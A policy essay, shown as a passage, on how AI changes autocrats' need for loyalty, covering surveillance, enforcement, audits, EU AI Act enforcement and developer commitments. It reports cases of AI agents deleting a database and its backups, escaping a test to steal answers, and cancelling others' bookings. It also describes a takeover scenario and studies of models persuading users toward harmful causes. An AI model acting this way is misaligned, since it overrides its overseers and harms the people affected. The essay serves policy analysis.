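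Many autocracies would also depend on foreign companies. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among the 17 partners. Gunitsky notes that OpenAI and Oracle will operate the country's giant new data centre. In June 2026, the American government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it cut off everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. A ruler whose police relied on those models would have lost them for more than two weeks.

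Foreign help has advantages for a ruler as well. Gunitsky points out that emperors and Gulf monarchs have long hired foreign guards, who have fewer local allies to plot with. A ruler can also download a model such as DeepSeek's and run it on computers he controls, so no supplier can switch it off, though he may still need to import the chips.

The two arguments depend on different assumptions about how much AI will be able to do without people. Gunitsky expects engineers to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who disagreed. Davidson and his co-authors consider systems that could do the engineering too. If such systems become possible, the digital praetorians are only a temporary problem for the ruler.

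### The last mile

Police can use software to find out where an opponent lives, but someone still has to go there. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that surveillance does not ensure enforcement, because the people who carry out a regime's orders can shirk, defect or disobey. This problem is separate from the calibration dilemma that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, since even a regime with a perfectly accurate list of opponents would need people willing to arrest them.

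More accurate surveillance can even make enforcement harder. If a system identifies ten times as many suspects, the police have ten times as many people to arrest, and some will be their own relatives. Officers who are willing to arrest strangers may warn their relatives instead. Surveillance can identify disloyal officers too, but the ruler then needs other officers to arrest them.

A ruler who brings in foreign militias, as Iran's government reportedly did in January 2026, needs less loyalty from his own people. Robots would also reduce that need.

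### Whether a machine can be loyal

The legal scholar Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states govern people with threats and with appeals to loyalty, sacrifice and honour, but an AI agent can't go to prison and has no feelings for the nation or the party. In Veitch's view, it can only simulate loyalty, and its behaviour may develop in ways the regime can't predict or correct.

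An AI system's lack of feeling matters less than Veitch suggests. Tanks aren't loyal either, and rulers still find them useful. A ruler needs an AI system to do what he wants reliably, including in situations nobody tested. He has no reason to punish a system that does this, so Veitch's point about punishment applies mainly to systems that have already failed, which a ruler can't frighten into obedience as he might frighten a general.

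*AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes three such failures from 2026. An AI agent that had difficulty with a routine task deleted a company's database and all its backups. An OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company to steal the answers to the test. A third system got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's bookings. Each system completed its task in a way that the people in charge had not intended.

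If a ruler told such a system to keep the capital quiet, it might shut down every telephone, including the hospitals'. Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI, warns in GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* that China may be dangerously overconfident about controlling the technology. Forethought considers a worse possibility, in which AI systems pretend to share a ruler's aims, help him take power, and later seize it for themselves.

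AI-based rule could still survive these problems. Human subordinates also misunderstand orders, lie and plot, and a ruler might reasonably prefer a machine that makes occasional mistakes to a general who wants to replace him. The population would gain little if the AI escaped the ruler's control, because it wouldn't necessarily obey anyone else.

### When people enforce orders and when machines do

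How much a ruler needs the public's loyalty depends largely on who would confront protesters. Suppose he has 50,000 soldiers and police and needs 20,000 of them to use force against a protest. If they support him at the same rate as the public, 60% support gives him 30,000 who will act, while 30% gives him only 15,000, and he may fall.

Rulers pay their security forces well and often recruit them from favoured groups, so these forces usually support the ruler more than the public does. But soldiers also watch each other, as citizens do in Kuran's model, and a few refusals to obey orders can lead to many more. AI songs, companions and official assistants that won over the public would therefore also strengthen the ruler's control over the security forces.

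Now suppose that machines do the same work and 50 engineers maintain them. Public support could fall to 5% without changing how many machines obey. But if each engineer independently had a 2% chance of betraying the ruler in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An engineer who can disable the machines' sensors might do far more damage than one deserter among 50,000 soldiers. If serious damage required two engineers, the chance of at least two betrayals in a year would be about 26%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the ruler's security would depend so heavily on how well engineers could check one another.

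| Who might stop the ruler | If people enforce orders | If machines enforce orders |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse to fire or change sides | Few are left to refuse |
| Officials | They can delay, leak or misreport | Few are left, if AI also runs the offices |
| Workers | They can strike | A strike costs the ruler little |
| Engineers | They can disrupt some services | They can disable or mislead the machines |
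| Foreign suppliers | They can withhold weapons and parts | They can also withhold models and chips |
| Protesters | They may win over soldiers | They have few soldiers to win over |

Every existing government belongs in the middle column. A country could move only partly into the last column, with drones over the main squares and ordinary police everywhere else. The public's loyalty would then matter less in the capital than in the provinces.

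### Elections and slow capture

A leader who has to win honest elections needs real public support even if he has advanced AI, because people who vote in secret are much harder to intimidate. Even a small shift in opinion can keep him in office if the race is close.

Leaders can also use popularity to remove the checks on their power one at a time, as Bukele's allies did with the limits on his re-election. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems for the whole executive branch and insists that they prioritize his directives. Journalists protest and officials resign, but he continues, and the courts allow it.

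If that president had been unpopular, congress and the courts would probably have found it easier to stop him. Mass loyalty could therefore matter most while a leader is building the system that will later make it unnecessary. Someone who watched only for devotion might notice the danger early, then wrongly conclude that it had passed when the leader's support fell a few years later.

Julia Ebner, who studies extremism, argues that personal loyalty to leaders backed by technology is replacing trust in institutions, and calls the result "tech-patrimonialism". Her examples include facial recognition under Putin and biometric surveillance in India under Narendra Modi. These mix popularity with coercion, so we can't tell from them how much of the change depends on loyalty. A leader doesn't always need devotion to take over institutions slowly, because people who are bored, divided or confused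 about what is happening may let him take away a court's powers even if they don't admire him.

### Why a ruler might want devotion anyway

A ruler with enough machines might still want the public's loyalty, partly because frightened people tend to keep quiet about problems. Sincere supporters are more willing to report that a dam is cracking or that a governor steals, but they may not want to believe that anything is wrong.

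Public loyalty would also help a ruler if a supplier withdrew its models or the machines failed during a crisis, because he could ask people to defend him. Without it, he could lose power within days. Loyalty may make his engineers less likely to betray him, too, if their parents, friends and neighbours admire him.

A ruler may also want devotion for its own sake, as Caplan says Stalin and Mao did and as the Party does in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Machines that secured his power would not remove that wish, and they would leave him freer to act on it.

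AI would also make it easier for a ruler to pursue his subjects' devotion. If he has already put an official assistant in every home for other purposes, he can have it praise him with very little extra effort or money. He might do so even if he had little use for their devotion, and they could not use strikes, soldiers or votes to make him stop.

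## How to judge a particular case and which safeguards help

An analyst can use the five links as a checklist for a particular country or company. The analyst should first write down who would gain the loyalty, which of the three outcomes is at issue (devotion to a leader, attachment to a system or a contented surrender of liberty), and how much private support the ruler had before AI was common. Without that starting figure, the analyst could easily credit AI with support it didn't create. In Burkina Faso, for example, acceptance of army rule had reached 66% before convincing AI videos of Traoré existed.

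No study has established danger levels for any of the links, so the thresholds an analyst uses have to be rules of thumb.

### What to measure for each link

Reach is best measured by the share of adults who get political information in a normal week from systems one actor controls. A share above half should worry an analyst, especially if schools and government offices use the same systems. View counts and user totals often overstate reach because they include foreigners and people who only use the systems for things like recipes. Counting only conversations about politics understates it, since an assistant that summarises the news or helps with history homework also gives people political information.

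Persuasion is harder to measure. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, describes five methods that she and her colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider, roughly in order of cost: tests of whether a model refuses, automated conversations with simulated users, attacks by expert testers, analysis of real chat logs, and randomised trials with people. She points out that automated tests can detect persuasive arguments in a model's answers but not their effect, which depends on the user, the setting and the length of the user's relationship with the model. To measure that effect, an analyst needs a trial, or a list experiment with placebo names. It would be worrying if private support rose by 5 percentage points more among people who used the assistant than among similar people who used a neutral one. Bigger rallies might only mean that AI had mobilised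 existing supporters. Even a small effect from one conversation could add up over hundreds.

To find out whether a change in opinion lasts, researchers should survey people again at least a month later, ideally after they have stopped using the system. An outage can provide that break. When Anthropic shut down two models in June 2026, for example, anyone who had surveyed users beforehand could have checked whether their opinions drifted back. It would be worrying if half of a shift remained after several months without contact. Heavy daily use might reflect only dependence, not loyalty. A state can repeat its message every week, so the rapid fading in most experiments shouldn't reassure anyone about state propaganda.

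To test whether people have access to rival voices, an analyst can put the same 50 or so questions, in the local language, to every assistant that people can easily get. The questions should cover the leader, comparable leaders abroad, and the government's known failures, which exiled journalists could help to list. If every assistant leaves out the same facts, that is a warning sign. A long list of apps is weak evidence of rival voices, since many run on the same few models. Assistants that refuse to discuss any politician often cause false alarms. They promote nobody, though they do keep some criticism from their users.

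In bad times, the worrying sign is that supporters make sacrifices for the ruler after a failure they know about and blame on him. People often mistake the regime's survival for evidence of this loyalty. A collapse in the ruler's approval is not reassuring if machines enforce his orders.

### Four cases

The table applies these checks to three countries and to an imaginary company in a democracy. Seven in ten adults there use the company's assistant every week, and the company's owner favours one politician.

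| Link | Burkina Faso | China | El Salvador | Imaginary company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Huge abroad, unknown at home | Worrying: the state licenses domestic assistants and blocks the main foreign ones | Growing: Grok is due to tutor over a million pupils | Worrying, though political use is unknown |
| Persuasion | Unknown | Textbooks shifted students' views; the effect of assistants is unknown | Support of about 90% comes mainly from safety, not AI | Up to 10 pp per conversation in experiments |
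| Lasting change | Unknown | Unknown for AI; trust fell when students read foreign news | High approval for years, but not because of AI | About a third left after a month; repetition untested |
| Rival voices | Worrying: journalists exiled or conscripted | Worrying: few people bypass the censorship | Weakened, but an election is due in February 2027 | Strong while people can switch |
| Bad times | He survived heavy attacks, but censorship hides them | Mixed: years of obedience, then protests against lockdowns | Approval dipped in 2026; a return of the gangs would test it harder | Unknown |

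Missing information doesn't mean a reading is low. More information is missing for Burkina Faso than for the other two countries because its government keeps researchers and reporters out, which is itself a bad sign for rival voices.

China is the only country of the three where the state clearly has both reach and weak rivals, but we lack evidence that its assistants add to the loyalty that schools and television already produced. In El Salvador, researchers can still record pupils' opinions in schools that don't yet have Grok and later compare them with the opinions of pupils in schools that got it early. If the company's favoured politician won office and put its assistant in every school and ministry, two of the company's readings would get worse within a year.

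### How to combine the links

Suppose an analyst estimates the chance that each link will hold for the imaginary company over the next ten years: 80% for reach, 40% for persuasion, 40% for lasting change, 30% for weak rivals and 30% for surviving bad times. If the links were independent, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.012, or 1.2%.

But all of them could become stronger at once if the politician won and banned every other assistant. If there is a one-in-four chance of that, each of the analyst's estimates is an average of two very different futures.

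| Link | Average | If one actor controls everything (1 in 4) | If nobody does (3 in 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 80% | 95% | 75% |
| Persuasion | 40% | 55% | 35% |
| Lasting change | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Weak rivals | 30% | 90% | 10% |
| Surviving bad times | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| All five | | 15% | 0.2% |

The overall chance is now 0.25 × 14.8% + 0.75 × 0.2% ≈ 3.9%, more than three times the first answer, even though the average for each link is unchanged. Nearly all of it comes from the future in which one actor controls everything. Stronger correlation could raise the overall chance further, but never above 30%, because all five links can't hold together more often than the least likely one holds.

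These inputs are invented, and changing them would change the result. An analyst should remember the size of the correction and where the risk lies. If a safeguard halved the chance of a takeover to one in eight, the total would fall to about 2%.

### Competition and the right to leave

Competing assistants make such a takeover harder and limit what any one of them can do in the meantime. If four assistants are equally popular and only one moves its users 8 percentage points towards a president, the average shift across all users is 2 points, compared with 8 if all four run on the same biased model.

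Customers who can leave have some power, as GPT-4o's return in August 2025 showed, but they have to notice a problem first. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) expect only a handful of leading companies, perhaps only one at the crucial time, and say these companies may copy one another. They also think users may tolerate mildly annoying behaviour rather than switch assistants. Competition might even favour sycophantic models, which would be bad for citizens but of little use to a single ruler, because each model would flatter its own user.

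The right to move one's data makes it easier to leave an AI assistant. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people get the data they gave a company in a machine-readable form and take it to another company. It generally doesn't cover what the company has inferred about them, which may be much of what they would miss after switching assistants.

### Audits and published instructions

An auditor looks for political bias by changing one thing, such as the leader's name or the language of the question, and keeping the rest the same. Hannah Waight and colleagues found the more favourable Chinese-language answers this way. The method works best on differences the auditor thought to look for.

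In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that gave models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for similar help from opposite sides of American politics. Grok 4 treated the two sides evenly in 96% of pairs. That same month, Grok praised its owner, Musk, extravagantly on X. Both can be true because a test of balance between left and right doesn't measure flattery of a model's owner.

Omissions are harder to catch, because an auditor, like a user, would already have to know about the president's brother and his import licences to notice that the assistant left them out. A company could also give auditors better answers than it gives the public, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to pollute less during emissions tests. Auditors can reduce that risk by collecting answers from volunteers who use the assistant normally. This also lets them see what the assistant tells people whose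 history it has stored.

Publishing a model's instructions gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec, the company's rulebook for its models, as part of its case against AI controlled by a few people. But published rules don't guarantee how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the latest version of the Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. And the instructions that xAI published didn't explain why Grok searched for Musk's opinions.

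Another gap arises when someone else builds an app on a company's model. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI's models should be objective by default, but users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective. A health ministry's chatbot could therefore have instructions that its users never see. A rule that requires publication should cover those instructions too.

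### What European law forbids

The EU's AI Act bans two uses of AI that matter here, manipulation and social scoring. The manipulation ban applies when a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to decide something they otherwise would not have, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The social scoring ban applies when an authority or company rates people on their behaviour or character and then treats them badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did.

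A city that refused train tickets to people who criticised the mayor would probably break the second rule. The first would be much harder to apply to an assistant that promotes a president. If it makes accurate but one-sided arguments, it does what any campaigner does. If it hides the brother's import licences, a regulator might call that deceptive but would still have to show significant harm, and voting for the president isn't obviously harmful. The examples that Simont Braun's *Boundaries Of AI* (2026) takes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines are about consumers: a game that uses personalised rewards to addict children, and scams aimed at old people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system that escapes these bans may still break other laws, such as the GDPR.

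Enforcement of the bans has barely begun. They took effect on 2 February 2025, but the enforcement rules applied only 18 months later. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) records that in May 2026, member states were still choosing the responsible authorities and thought there was too little practical experience to judge how well the bans worked.

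Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has supervised assistants whose makers also built the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities supervise most others. Companies that break the AI Act's bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. AP's *EU to Crack Down on AI Deepfakes, Illicit Imagery and Hacking* (2026) reports that the EU can also cut a company off from its market.

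The first actions have mostly concerned other dangers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some were about safety, security and independent testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Those summaries could help researchers see how much state media text a model was trained on, though the Commission wants them mainly for copyright reasons.

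No public case has yet tested whether the ban on manipulation covers political persuasion. Denmark's digital agency announced in September that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices, in telemarketing among other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). A new ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The Commission is also planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agents that hacked other organisations (Bloomberg, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

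The Act also requires the makers of the most advanced models to address "harmful manipulation" as a large-scale risk. This requirement may prove more useful than the ban because it doesn't depend on finding a victim. A voluntary code helps companies show that they comply, but the legal duties apply whether or not they sign it. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

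### What developers promise

The leading developers treat persuasion differently. OpenAI used to track it as a risk in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which tests a model must pass before release. In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion there and said it would deal with the problem through the Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI has caught real campaigns through these investigations, including the Russian and Iranian ones in October 2026. But under that framework, greater persuasiveness no longer triggers extra safeguards before a model's release.

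Google DeepMind moved the other way in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. A model that crosses it needs extra safeguards. The word "substantially" is a weakness, because a shift of one percentage point across a country could decide an election, yet an evaluator could reasonably find that it was not substantial.

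Other promises concern seizures of power. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. This is meant to restore the refusals that would disappear when machines replace soldiers and officials. MacAskill and Davidson give the example of the 1991 Soviet coup, whose plotters ordered the Alpha Group, an elite unit, to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering. The unit's commanders refused, and the coup collapsed.

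They also imagine how such a rule could fail. A general tells an AI system to set up a regiment that is loyal only to him and able to break the law. The system obeys the law itself, but nobody has forbidden it to create systems that don't, so it does as he asks.

The main counterargument MacAskill and Davidson consider is more general. Customers may prefer models that refuse less, and people who want power can split a task into innocent parts or retrain the model. The two reply that constitutional crises are too rare for the market to shape how a model behaves in one, so a developer can choose good behaviour at little commercial cost. That seems right for ordinary customers but is less convincing for armies, whose leaders may insist on a model that never refuses. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, but the company also has models for specialised uses that don't fully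 fit the constitution.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises the company's rules around five values. One is human agency, which includes helping people make their own decisions, but the foundation is faithfulness to human intent. These can conflict if a government builds an app for its citizens and intends it to reduce their agency. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had already ruled out using its models for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic life. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions and judged the new one similar in philosophy and practice.

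### Do models refuse?

Researchers can check whether models behave as promised. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) told models to persuade a simulated user on 600 topics, from whether cake is better than pie to whether the user should kidnap people. A separate model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade.

Many leading models tried to persuade users even on the most harmful topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that the user should join the terrorist group ISIS. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade in about 30% of the most harmful cases. GPT-4o refused 10–40% of the time on such topics, but almost never refused after the researchers retrained it to ignore its safeguards. After the researchers told Google about the results, a later version of Gemini 2.5 argued for extreme positions less often, by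 at least 50 percentage points.

A good score on this test would still be weak evidence about mass loyalty. A ruler needs a model that will tell millions of people he is doing well, which most models will write for anyone, rather than one that recruits terrorists. In the experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, no model refused to argue its side on university fees. Models shouldn't necessarily refuse, since an honest candidate may want the same help. A better test would keep the message the same and vary the circumstances. For example, it could compare a request for one campaign leaflet with a ministry's request to secretly add the leaflet's argument to every citizen's homework help.

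### Arguing back with AI

AI can also help people resist persuasion. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 argue against it for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. This effect was much more durable than those of the policy conversations, perhaps because the AI answered each person's own reasons.

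However, the participants had agreed to the conversation, and devoted followers of a leader might refuse, just as many Beijing students at first ignored uncensored news. An AI critic would probably help doubters most, for example by telling them about the import licences when they wonder why bread costs so much. Someone also has to run the critic, and a government could offer an official "fact-checker" that argued people out of true beliefs just as patiently.

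### What a determined government could switch off

Most of these safeguards depend on a government that tolerates them.

| Safeguard | How a government could disable it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Competing assistants | Block them or license only obedient ones | Models that people have already downloaded |
| Outside audits | Deny access and arrest local auditors | Tests by foreigners who can reach the assistant |
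| Published instructions | Order the company to keep them secret | Leaks, and instructions that users extract |
| EU bans | Understaff the national authority or claim national security, which the Act exempts | The AI Office's powers over the largest providers |
| Developers' rules and refusals | Retrain a downloadable model | The loss of the best models, if their makers won't cooperate |
| AI counter-argument | Block it or punish people for using it | Conversations at home |

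A company acting alone could disable far fewer safeguards than a state could. It can hide its instructions and turn auditors away, but it can't ban its competitors or arrest people who compare its answers with theirs. The safeguards are therefore strongest against the imaginary company and weakest against China, where the state has already removed several of them.

Burkina Faso and El Salvador are intermediate cases. Neither builds its own leading AI models, so a foreign supplier's refusal could still slow their governments. El Salvador also has an election ahead. An elected leader usually needs time to remove courts and rivals, and safeguards have to work during that time.

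Downloaded models are the hardest item in the table to take back. A teacher could keep one on an old laptop with no internet connection, and no ministry could change its answers remotely. But the model would slowly go out of date. It would have no information about last month's bread shortage, though it could explain how earlier governments had hidden famines.
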